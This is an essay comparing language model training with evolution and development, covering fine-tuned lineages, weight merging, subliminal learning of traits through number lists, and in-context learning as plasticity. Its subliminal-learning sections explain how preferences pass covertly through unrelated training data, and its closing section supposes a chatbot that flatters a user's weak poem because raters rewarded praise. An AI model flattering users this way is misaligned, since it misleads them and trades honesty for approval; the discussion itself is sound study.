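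Suppose the company keeps the base model and makes two copies, fine-tuning one on medicine and the other on programming. Neither copy is a better candidate than the other for being a later stage of the base model, which still exists unchanged, so "offspring" fits better here. Yet each copy may have gone through the same kind of updates as the chatbot. The difference is that the lineage has branched, which depends on what other files exist rather than on how the weights in any one file changed. The same question arises when a bacterium divides.

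An experiment by Gilestro shows that the number of generations can mean little. Three lineages started from one base model with 1.5 billion weights, which stayed fixed. In each of six generations, a child inherited its parent's adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, and trained it on 300 examples of a new skill, such as answering science questions, and 150 examples of earlier skills. Lineages kept separate from one another ended with an average accuracy of 79.6 percent across the six skills, and a single model that learned the same series of skills reached 80 percent. A large difference would have been surprising, because the two procedures are nearly identical except that Gilestro counts each new skill as a new generation in the first.

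Real model families branch unevenly. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 language model through five generations. Of the model's 18 children, 13 were quantizations, copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory, and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tuned. A quantized copy is easy to regard as the same individual in a smaller file, since it has learned nothing new.

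### How deep the changes go

If fine-tuning replaced most of what pretraining had built, each fine-tuned model might seem to be a new model rather than a continuation of the pretrained one. Fine-tuning methods differ in how many of the pretrained weights they change.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly available models before and after fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, 86 percent were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example responses, left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

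Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training text. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers the model already tends to give, which takes only small adjustments, whereas supervised examples often come from outside the model. Techniques for keeping a model near its starting point had little effect.

The share of weights that change is only a rough measure of how deeply fine-tuning changes a model, because small changes to every weight may matter less than large changes to a few. Even when reinforcement learning changed only a small share of the weights, the changes appeared in nearly every layer, so they were not confined to one part of the network.

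Fine-tuning can use far less data than pretraining. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning one of these models on ten thousand short lists of numbers, less than a millionth of that amount, can change the animal it names as its favourite.

How easily people can reverse fine-tuning depends on how they did it and what they kept. Many use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights alone and learns a correction to them. For each matrix of weights, W₀, the fine-tuned model uses

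W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared dimension, called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, but a correction of rank 8 has only 64,000. Removing the correction restores the base model exactly, whereas no animal can return to the state it was in before it learned something. If engineers fine-tune all the weights directly, they can restore the base model exactly only if they saved a copy. Further training might bring back the old behaviour, but probably with different weights.

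### When descendants become different species

The best-known definition of a species, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, is a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with other groups. Engineers can do something roughly equivalent to interbreeding with models by averaging the weights of two or more, and the merged model sometimes combines their skills. In one of Gilestro's tests, a merger of three specialist models scored 65 percent overall, compared with 59 percent for the best of the three.

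By this test, ancestry matters more than behaviour. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shared pretrained start as perhaps the most critical condition for merging. Models fine-tuned from one base tend to stay in the same low-loss region, so an average of their weights also works. Models trained independently end up in separate regions, and their average falls in a high-loss region between them. Two chatbots from different pretraining runs might count as different species even if they gave similar answers, while a medical model and a programming model from the same base would count as the same species.

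Within a model family, the boundary between continuing one life and starting a new generation is gradual. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned copies of a language model on seven tasks, for between 2 and 2,048 steps, and then merged copies trained for the same number of steps. All but one of the merging methods worked best at 256 steps. *Model Merging* (2026) similarly reports no gain from merging fully trained models instead of models that had seen their data once. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that models varied widely in how well they merged, which depended most on how well the base model already did on the new task.

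Gilestro looked for the cause of failed mergers in 39 pairs of specialist models. The damage was concentrated in pairs that had learned contradictory conventions. Measures of how often the two models disagreed on the same questions helped predict the damage, but the distance between their weights did not. Pairs that had only trained longer on different tasks mostly merged without much damage. Gilestro had to teach the conflicting conventions deliberately, and did not see lineages become incompatible this way on their own.

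The six-generation experiment complicates this explanation. When every lineage had to merge with another in each generation, accuracy eventually fell from 65 to 27 percent. One possible cause was a conflict between two skills, one requiring answers of "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". But when these skills were taught earlier or later, the timing of the collapse did not change to match. Merging with an ancestor from three generations back did less harm, giving 66 percent accuracy, though this was still worse than never merging. Some plants can similarly breed with later generations, because their seeds survive in the soil for years before sprouting.

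The term "new species" therefore fits a new pretraining run much better than another round of fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from the same base can become hard to merge, but this mostly happens gradually, and people can often merge them again by choosing an earlier checkpoint.

### Family resemblance in two million models

If fine-tuned models are offspring, researchers should be able to measure what they inherit. Laufer and colleagues tried this with 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Developers can record which model they started from, and the team used these records to build family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep.

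The study treated each model's metadata, the text listing details such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. It compared models by the terms in their metadata, giving more weight to rare terms. As expected, related models were more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with children more like their parent than like each other. Suppose each label has a 15 percent chance of changing at random, and has so many possible values that two changes almost never match. A child would then share 85 percent of its labels with its parent, but siblings would share only about 72 percent, because a label has to stay unchanged in both of them to match. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if many of them change in the same way.

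Laufer and colleagues found consistent directions of change between parent models and their children. The licence differed in 15 percent of parent–child pairs. When they arranged the 20 most common licences in a single order, 84 percent of the changes went in the same direction, generally from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Models also went from supporting many languages to supporting only English, and a child's description was on average about half as long as its parent's.

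These trends span many generations, but each comparison is between a child and its own parent, so the changes belong to the second term of the Price equation, not the covariance term. A permissive licence could become common this way without helping any model have more descendants. Much of the evolutionary change in fine-tuning families can therefore be transformational.

The study is weaker evidence about what training passes on, because the labels are not part of the weights. People choose the licences, and software fills in some of the descriptions. About 30 percent of the derived models had descriptions with phrases such as "automatically generated". Sibling models may therefore look alike because their developers used the same tools.

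### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on behaviour give more direct evidence of inheritance, and some do not involve copying changed weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the experiment and repeat part of it. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard incorrectly formatted output and use the rest to fine-tune a "student" that starts as a copy of the same base model. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher that wasn't given the instruction. When asked for a favourite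 animal, the first student is often much more likely than the control to name the owl.

In this version, the teacher's preference comes from its prompt and its weights never change, but the student still ends up with the preference in its own weights. This goes further than passing on the results of training, because a temporary state of one model has become a lasting trait of another.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for several animals in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using 10,000 examples per teacher. The effect was stronger for politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, compared with about 78 percent for the student of a teacher that preferred him. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them, and Ministral, a French model of similar size,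 showed almost no effect.

Skills can pass in this way as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model trained on counting letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student trained on these answers got better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the base model's accuracy of 26.6 percent.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers under that prompt but only 13 percent with an empty one, close to its starting rate of 9 percent.

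Later experiments contradict the claim in the earlier paper's title. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that different LoRA ranks need different learning rates. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect weakened as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data. Penalties that kept the weights small or close to their starting values strengthened the effect too, so LoRA is one of several constraints that amplify it.

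Feng and colleagues suspect that a constrained student has to find a simple change that accounts for the numbers, and that adopting the teacher's preference is one. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half the effect disappeared.

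This would explain why Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly between models with the same starting point. Networks that train separately represent things differently, so a direction that affects one network's numbers may not affect another's in the same way. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's directions made OLMo, an open research model, worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the starting point has to match in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia, a family of small research models that includes versions with different starting weights and versions trained on the same data in a different order. They counted how many students showed a stronger preference than every control student. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 5 percent of runs.

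| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In these models, the effect is much stronger between close relatives, and sharing the starting weights matters more than sharing the order of the data. Among OLMo models, however, shared starting weights gave no clear advantage, though 86 percent of students beat every control when they came from the same pretrained model as the teacher, compared with 37 to 48 percent otherwise. Even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, 14 percent of students beat every control.

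Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of on the numbers it generated. Preferences then passed between different models about as readily as within one. This is partly because the probabilities include those of the animal names, even when the text never mentions an animal. When the researchers removed these names from the calculation in one version of the method, the effect fell sharply.

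Common ancestry helps a model inherit traits through data but is not always necessary. The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student models' language ability, so they may overstate what happens in ordinary use. Still, a model can inherit traits from models that are not its ancestors, much as bacteria take up genes from unrelated bacteria, and a family tree that records only copied weights will miss this inheritance.

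## Is in-context learning the model's lifetime learning?

A model can inherit preferences through copied weights and sometimes through data, but what it learns from a prompt usually disappears when the conversation ends. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, much as ploughing doesn't change a horse's DNA. Buckman's argument that training corresponds to evolution depended on this contrast between slow change that equips an individual and fast learning by the individual.

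*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) made the comparison precise enough to test. It likens a model's weights to a genotype and in-context learning to plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. Its example is the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and tail spine when it detects chemicals from its predators. Without these chemicals, a genetically identical flea grows neither and saves the energy.

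In one species the defence is a large crest. In *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala*, Weiss, Leimann and Tollrian (2015) exposed young animals to chemicals from the backswimmer, an insect that hunts them by sight. Crests appeared two moults later, at most 48 hours after exposure. When the researchers covered the animals' first antennae with glue, the crests did not appear on time. The glue came off at the next moult, and the crests followed two moults after that. The response required a cue to reach the animals, but no change in their genes.

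Evolutionary theory predicts that such flexibility, called plasticity, will do well where conditions change often and reliable cues show what they are. Fixed traits are predicted to do better where conditions are stable, cues are poor, or flexibility has serious drawbacks. Text contains both stable and changing information. The capital of France is the same in nearly every document, so a model can store it in its weights. The name of the main character differs from story to story, but the model can usually get it from the opening lines.

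### Stable tasks and reliable prompts

Ku and colleagues tested the prediction on small transformers with four layers, which they trained for 50,000 updates on two kinds of problem. In the first, sinusoid regression, the prompt gives ten points on a wave and the model has to predict the wave's height at another position. The wave is

y = A sin(x + φ)

where A sets its height and φ shifts it sideways. To make the cues less reliable, the researchers added random errors to the heights in the prompt. They controlled stability with a number α between 0 and 1. At each update, the new values of A and φ were α times the old ones plus (1 − α) times freshly drawn ones. The wave is therefore new at every update if α is 0, and never changes if α is 1.

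The second problem used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from different alphabets. Each of its 1,623 characters had a label, 0 or 1. A prompt showed two labelled images and a third that the model had to label, which showed the same character as one of the first two. The model could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. The researchers made cues unreliable by putting wrong labels in some prompts, and made the task unstable by letting each character's true label flip at random between updates.

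To find out which source a model was using, they gave it prompts whose examples followed a different task from the one it was training on. Each problem then had one answer according to the prompt and another according to the current training task. The score was

S = E_w / (E_p + E_w)

where E_p is the model's error measured against the prompt's answer and E_w is its error measured against the training task's answer. If these errors are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.9, and the model is mostly following the prompt. A score near 0 means that it is answering from its weights. Scores near 0.5 are harder to read, since a model could get one by blending the two answers or by fitting neither.

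The results mostly matched the theory. In stable tasks, models came to answer from their weights, and the score fell sharply as α approached 1. In unstable tasks with reliable cues, models followed the prompt.

For Omniglot, the reliability of the cues mattered most whenever α was below 0.95. Even at 0.95, each label has a 2.5 percent chance of flipping at every update. Each update used 128 problems, so if all characters are equally common, the model has to label a given character about once every 13 updates. By the next time a character comes up, there is about a one in four chance that its label is different. Whether a task is stable therefore depends on how fast the weights can change, just as a climate may be stable over a water flea's lifetime but not over a tree's.

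The sinusoid result has a complication. Mixing old values with new ones makes the waves last longer, but it also makes them more alike. The spread of A and φ settles at

√((1 − α)/(1 + α))

of its value when α is 0, which is a third when α is 0.8. A single average wave, stored in the weights, is then a fair answer to most problems. The sinusoid experiment therefore mixes the effect of stability with the effect of having less variety to deal with. The Omniglot experiment avoids this, because about half the labels are 0 and half are 1 at every level of stability.

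### Which strategy comes first

Models often changed strategy during training, but in opposite directions on the two tasks. When the Omniglot labels were fixed, models began by copying from the prompt and gradually came to rely on their weights. In the sinusoid task with α at 0.8, they began by relying on their weights and later learned to use the prompt.

Ku and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each strategy is to learn. In Omniglot, copying a label only requires finding the matching image, whereas memorising labels for 1,623 characters takes many examples. In the sinusoid task, storing one average curve is easy, but using the prompt means fitting a curve to ten points in a single calculation. They measured difficulty by training models in conditions where only one strategy could work and adding up the loss over all of training. The total was lower for the prompt strategy in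 Omniglot and for the weight strategy in the sinusoid task, so in both cases the easier strategy came first.

They then made memorising easier by reducing the number of characters to 100. Seeing every character at least once takes roughly N ln N problems, where N is the number of characters, so it now took about 460 problems instead of 12,000. With very stable labels (α = 0.999) and prompts that were right 95 percent of the time, models now relied on their weights first, scoring below 0.2, and on the prompt later.

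This is good evidence that difficulty determines which strategy comes first. The later shift to relying on the prompt is harder to explain, because the labels were so stable that relying on memory should have worked better. The learning rate fell throughout training, which may be part of the reason, since weights that change more and more slowly cannot keep up with labels that still flip occasionally.

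### Why in-context learning can fade

Ku and colleagues compare the shift from prompt to weights in Omniglot to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that at first needs an environmental cue later appears without it. The standard example is Waddington's heat-shocked flies.

In-context learning can fade as training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled images followed by one to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the prompt always contained the answer. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the models could instead memorise the answer. Their ability to use new labels from the prompt rose to a peak and then declined, while the loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed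 the decline because training stopped after 500,000 updates, before the peak.

Making the networks deeper did not prevent the decline. Using more characters slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it for as long as the experiments ran. The researchers did not test large language models, but they suggested that the many rare words in ordinary text might postpone the decline in those models, which could explain why nobody had reported it.

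The later study *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined what replaces in-context learning. It used a two-layer network, with only two labelled images of characters in each prompt. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network at first followed the swap, but late in training it gave the label it had learned for the character. But it still needed that label to appear somewhere in the prompt. The finished network chose the right label over the other one 98.7 percent of the time when the right label was attached to the wrong image, but did little better than chance when that label was missing from the prompt.

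So the weights had stored which label belonged to which character, but the network used the prompt to narrow the choice. This is only partial assimilation, because a fully assimilated trait would appear without any cue.

The prompt strategy also seems to have depended on the strategy that replaced it. When the researchers trained a network on data that only the prompt could help with, it made almost no progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data, it learned quickly. Biologists have long discussed the reverse relationship, the Baldwin effect, in which plasticity helps a population survive in new conditions until fixed traits evolve. Ku and colleagues leave open whether early in-context learning similarly speeds up learning in the weights.

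The 2025 study suggests that the prompt strategy loses out because the matches are imperfect. The image in the prompt and the image to be labelled were usually different drawings of the same character, so the network had to recognise that they showed the same character. When the drawings were identical, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a larger network like those of the 2023 study.

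### Perfect cues

Ku and colleagues found one case that did not fit the biological prediction. Models kept following the prompt even when the Omniglot labels never changed and the prompts were always right. Evolutionary theory predicts fixed traits in such a stable environment, because plasticity takes resources to maintain. They suggest that a transformer may need almost no resources to maintain in-context learning, or that memorising the labels may be too hard.

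A simpler explanation is the difference in loss. A model that copies labels from the prompt cannot get its average loss below about 0.20 if those labels are right 95 percent of the time, while a model that has memorised fixed labels in its weights can reach 0. Training can therefore reduce the loss by shifting the model from copying to memorising. If the labels in the prompt are always right, copying can also bring the loss to 0, so memorising offers little further reduction.

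Biological theory makes the same exception when it is stated fully. In *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* (2017), Scheiner, Barfield and Holt simulated populations in which the average trait of a genotype is

a + dE

where E is the environment, a is the fixed part of the trait and d is the strength of the plastic response. The best trait value always equals E. Suppose the environment jumps from 0 to 3 and stays there. A genotype with a = 0 and d = 1 then has an average trait of 3, and so does one with a = 3 and d = 0. Selection has no reason to favour the second unless plasticity is costly or makes development less accurate.

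In the simulations, as predicted, plasticity usually rose quickly in the first 25 generations after the jump. It then levelled off if it was accurate and carried no fitness penalty, and slowly declined if it carried a penalty or added random errors to the trait. An Omniglot model with perfect prompts resembles the first case, so this version of the theory predicts its behaviour. Imperfect labels and imperfect matches between drawings resemble the added errors, which would explain why in-context learning fades when they are present.

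The persistence in Ku and colleagues' experiment may also be temporary. Their models saw 6.4 million problems, while the two-layer network in the 2025 study shifted from relying on the prompt to relying on its weights between about 3 million and 20 million. The experiments differ too much to compare these numbers directly, but longer training might have produced a different result.

### Selected flies and a single network

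Waddington's flies and the Omniglot models both came to depend less on a cue, but in different ways. In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (2025), Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues repeated Waddington's procedure with a different trait, extra wing veins. In each generation they heat-shocked the pupae and bred from the flies that developed extra veins. From the eighth generation onwards, some offspring in a genetically mixed population developed extra veins without a heat shock. Further selection at normal temperatures spread the trait to the whole population.

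The researchers traced the change to gene variants that the flies already carried. Heat made the effects of these variants visible, and selection then made the variants common. The researchers could also breed flies with extra veins without any heat, by selecting the few that had them anyway. Of the four inbred lines they tried, only one assimilated the trait, another never did, and two died out after three generations of heat shocks.

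In the Price equation, assimilation in flies belongs mostly to the first term, sorting among the members of a population. Each Omniglot run changed one set of weights, with no selection among models, so the model's shift from relying on the prompt to relying on its weights belongs to the second term, change in the members.

Inside the network, the shift between the prompt strategy and the memory strategy was largely a transformation of one into the other, rather than sorting between competing variants. For part of the training both contributed to the answers, and the balance moved from one to the other, but the 2025 study found that they shared most of their machinery. The same second-layer heads copied the label in both strategies. The first-layer heads at first attended to the previous token, as in the induction circuit, and later attended to their own position. Freezing the first layer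 partway through training stopped the network's behaviour from changing.

Ku and colleagues claim only that the two systems respond in similar ways to how predictable their surroundings are, not that they share a mechanism. The comparison with flies doesn't undermine this weaker claim, which can be used to predict what kind of training data will make a model rely on its prompt. But the claim can't be used to explain that reliance the way a biologist explains assimilation, by referring to the flies that did not get to breed.

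Researchers also disagree about how often assimilation happens outside laboratories. Scheiner and colleagues think it is unlikely in the form Waddington proposed, because environments rarely stay stable long enough. Sabarís and colleagues think there is ample evidence of it in nature.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

The comparison with plasticity assumes a sharp difference between fixed weights and the temporary effects of a prompt. Some researchers argue that the difference is smaller than it looks. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change to its weights would.

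A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, attention first gathers information from earlier tokens, and a second part then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be what attention passes on for some token when there is no earlier text, and a_C what it passes on when there is. In a simplified block, the weight change that would replace the earlier text is

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

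With single numbers instead of matrices, suppose W is 2, a is 1 and a_C is 1.5. With the earlier text, the result is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Without it, the block would need a weight of 3 to give the same result, so the text has the same effect as adding 1 to the weight.

Dherin and colleagues extended the result to full transformers and confirmed it numerically in a ten-layer network. They note that the network never performs the calculation with altered weights, and that the equivalent change is different for each token, so no single new set of weights does exactly what the prompt does. For example, if a second token has an a of 2 and an a_C of 2.2, the weight that would reproduce its result is 2.2 instead of 3.

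They also show that the implied weight changes, as each token of the prompt arrives, can be written as steps of gradient descent. By their own account this is mostly algebra, since any series of additions to the weights can be written that way. Their experiments on a small transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships are more informative. The implied changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples. But as with Frank's law, two processes can fit the same equation and still be different. Fine-tuning changes the weights stored in the model's file, while a prompt leaves them as they were.

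*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats the whole model as a set of learners, one inside another, that update at different rates. In an ordinary transformer, the two extremes are attention, which adapts to every new token, and the weights that store long-term knowledge, which stop changing when training ends. In this view, pretraining is itself in-context learning, with the entire training set as its context.

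That conclusion follows from a broad definition, which counts any adaptation to a stream of information as in-context learning. The definition usefully shows that pretraining and prompting differ in timescale, but it leaves out the difference that matters most for inheritance. As Behrouz and colleagues themselves note, what a model learns from a prompt does not pass into its weights. They compare a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

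The separation between in-context learning and the weights is the closest thing a language model has to Weismann's barrier. A conversation affects only the model's temporary activity, which can't change the weights unless engineers build a way for it to do so.

### Whose lifetime?

If weights are a genotype, it is unclear what the individual is. One weight file can serve thousands of conversations at once, and the model adapts to each separately. This resembles a clone of water fleas spread over many ponds. *Transcriptional profiling of predator-induced phenotypic plasticity in Daphnia pulex* notes that different predators can produce different and sometimes opposite changes in members of the same clone. The individual would then be the model in one conversation, and its life would end with that conversation.

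This conflicts with the description of training as development, in which the individual is a set of weights that persists through many updates. If Byrnes is right that training is lifetime learning, adapting to a prompt is more like an adult following an argument than a lifetime of learning. Each description works for some purposes, but combining them causes confusion, because if pretraining is the model's childhood, the pretrained weights cannot also be the genes it was born with.

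Another objection is that in-context learning does not accumulate. A songbird that learns its song in its first year still has it in later years, and can build on it. A model starts every conversation from the same point. In this respect it is more like the water flea, which grows a crest in response to present danger, though the flea needs up to two days to do so and the model responds at once.

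Some people doubt that adapting to a prompt is learning, because the model may only be recognising a kind of problem it met in training. In the sinusoid task, each wave is new, but it is always a sine wave, and the model has had 50,000 updates to learn what sine waves are like. By that standard, a good deal of animal learning would not count either. Mayr's newly hatched goose inherits nearly everything about following a parent except which object to follow, and biologists still say it learns that.

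In one way, in-context learning fits the role of lifetime learning better than gradient descent does, because no program computes a loss during an ordinary conversation. The prompt provides examples or instructions, and habits formed in training determine how the model uses them. In this respect the model is like a young songbird, which also learns by an internal standard.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning compared

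| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | All the weights, starting from random values | Some or all of the trained weights, or a small added set | The network's temporary activity, but no weights |
| How long it lasts | Until further training overwrites it | Until further training overwrites it, or someone removes the added set | Until the text is no longer in the prompt |
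| Who inherits it | Every copy of the base model and every model fine-tuned from it | Copies of the fine-tuned model and their descendants | Nobody, unless someone saves the text or trains on it |
| What sets the standard of success | The token that comes next in the training text | Example responses, people's preferences or a program that checks answers | The prompt, as the trained network interprets it |

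In practice, the columns are less separate. Many chatbots can save notes about a user, such as "vegetarian, lives in Leeds", and add them to the prompt in later conversations. The adaptation then outlasts the conversation, even though the weights stay the same. Because the notes are ordinary text, a model from a different pretraining run can use them too. Passing on notes this way is more like young birds copying a song from older ones than like inheriting weights.

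Information in a prompt can also end up in a model's weights, as in the 2026 experiments on subliminal learning. Dherin and colleagues tried a more direct method. For each of up to 100 questions, they calculated the weight change equivalent to a prompt, then found the single change that best fitted all of them. With enough questions, this single change worked nearly as well as the prompt on questions they had not used. The conversion is therefore possible, but they tested it only on one transformer block and simple numerical problems, so it may not work for a long conversation.

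Continual training would weaken the barrier further, because a model's weights would keep changing as it processes new material. The usual difficulty is that new learning overwrites old. Gilestro's 2026 experiment dealt with this by mixing in examples of earlier skills. Behrouz and colleagues instead propose a network whose blocks of weights update at different intervals, for example one every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. The fast block adapts and forgets quickly, but what it loses may survive in the slow block and can later be recovered from there. They built such a model, called Hope, and report promising results when it has to learn new languages or answer questions about new documents.

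In such a model, the durations of changes would form a range instead of separate categories, and there would be no point at which training ended and use began. What a copy inherited would depend on when someone made it.

During pretraining, many optimisers keep running averages of recent gradients, which hold information about how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Behrouz and colleagues point out that these averages are lost when pretraining ends, which can make it harder for the model to learn new things later. A fine-tuned model often starts from the weights alone, so it inherits what its parent learned but not the averages that could have helped it learn more.

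## What can no longer be explained when one training run stands for both histories?

The timescales on which a language model learns blend into one another, and none of them clearly separates the history of an individual from that of its ancestors. Which explanations we lose as a result depends on what an evolutionary history explains. Philosophers of biology have argued about this since the 1980s, often using an imaginary classroom as an example.

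Suppose a school admits only children who can already read well. The admission rule explains why every pupil in the class reads well, but not why any one pupil, such as Anna, can read. To explain that, we need to know about her parents, her teachers and her books. Elliott Sober, who introduced the example in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), argued that natural selection has the same limit. It can explain why most members of a population have a trait, but not why an organism has the traits it does "rather than the very same individual having different ..." (Helgeson 2013, *What selection can and cannot explain*). In the Price equation, admission belongs to the covariance term, and Anna's lessons belong to the term for change in the members.

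Karen Neander replied that the classroom example leaves out the most important feature of natural selection, that it is cumulative. Admission happens once and adds nothing to what any child can do. Evolution builds a complex organ such as an eye through a long series of mutations, and selection for the early ones affects whether the later ones come together in one animal.

Suppose a trait needs two mutations, each of which arises in one birth in a million, and the population has a million births per generation. If only one animal carries the first mutation and it has one offspring, the chance that this offspring has both is one in a million. If selection has already spread the first mutation to everyone, about one animal per generation will be born with both. Selection made the combination about a million times more likely, even though it didn't cause the second mutation. *Natural Selection*,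 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's overview of the debate, calls this the creative view of selection. Razeto-Barry and Frick, two philosophers who defend a version of it, grant that selection cannot explain the origin of a trait that needs only one mutation.

On Sober's view, selection may well help explain how a complex trait arises in a population, but it does not explain the traits of individuals. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, sets out Sober's answer to Neander step by step. In a species where each organism has one parent, organism 2 has trait B and leaves no offspring. Organism 3 has trait G and leaves two offspring, organisms 4 and 5, which inherit G. If selection had favoured B instead, organism 3 might have left no offspring, and organism 4 would never have existed. Or organism 3 might have reproduced anyway, and organism 4 would still have G. Organism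 4 would not have B in either case. Sober compares selection to a diner's sweet tooth, which explains why the waiter brings a dessert but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

The argument depends on the assumption that organism 4 could not have had a different parent. Some critics reject that assumption. Birch accepts it but rejects the idea that a cause helps explain why one thing happened rather than another only if changing that cause alone would have brought about the other. Suppose leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris each prevent a traveller from taking the train from London to Paris. Removing either obstacle alone would not have got the traveller to Paris, so by this test neither helps explain why the traveller is stuck in London, which is absurd.

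Birch prefers a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which we imagine the most plausible way the other outcome could have occurred and identify what would have had to be different. For a bat to have feathers rather than fur, its ancestors would have needed both different mutations and different selection pressures, so selection helps explain the bat's fur. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, has since defended Sober, arguing that critics such as Birch misunderstand what it takes to explain one outcome rather than another.

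### When the feedback acts on the individual itself

This dispute hardly arises for a trained model. Joel Pust, one of Sober's defenders, held that selection could explain an individual's trait only if some change in the selection pressures would have given the same individual a different trait. Organisms fail this condition because an organism born to different parents would be a different individual. Networks meet it easily. If engineers who rewarded flattery had rewarded candour instead, the same starting weights would have become a candid model, so training is more like the lessons that taught Anna to read than the rule that admitted her.

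In one respect, a training history explains more than natural selection does on Sober's view. Birch worries that if Sober is right, nothing explains why an individual animal suits its surroundings. A biologist could know exactly how a chameleon grows its long, sticky tongue and still be amazed when it hatches, climbs a tree and catches an insect. A full account of a network's development does explain why the network suits its task, because each update responded to an error and reduced it.

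But this explanation remains developmental, even if some of the feedback works by selection. Witteveen discusses an imaginary species in which a trait develops normally only if a certain proportion of an animal's neighbours have it, and selection maintains that proportion. Selection affects how each individual turns out, but Witteveen still classes the explanation as developmental because it describes how the individual acquired the trait during its own life.

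A company applies an admission rule to AI when it saves several versions of a chatbot and releases the one people like best. If that version flatters its users, the company's choice explains why the public gets a flattering chatbot. To learn why that version flatters, we have to look at its training.

### Four questions about flattery

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem, and the chatbot calls it wonderful. We can ask Tinbergen's four questions about this flattery, as we can about a sparrow's song.

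| | A sparrow's song | A chatbot's flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Longer days alter the bird's hormones, and air passes through its singing organ | The poem and the user's message produce activity in the network that makes words of praise probable |
| Development | The young male listened to adults and practised | The model learned to write praise from text, and updates made praise more probable because raters preferred it |
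| Function | Singing attracts mates and keeps rivals away | Praise won the raters' approval |
| Evolutionary history | Song changed over many generations from the forms it took in the bird's ancestors | Early updates taught the model to imitate kind remarks, and later ones made it use them more often |

The answers about the sparrow describe different events. He listened and practised during his first year, while the events that made song common happened to thousands of generations of other birds. The last three answers about the chatbot all describe the same series of updates, which we can call its upbringing, the reason flattery succeeded, or the latest stage in its history.

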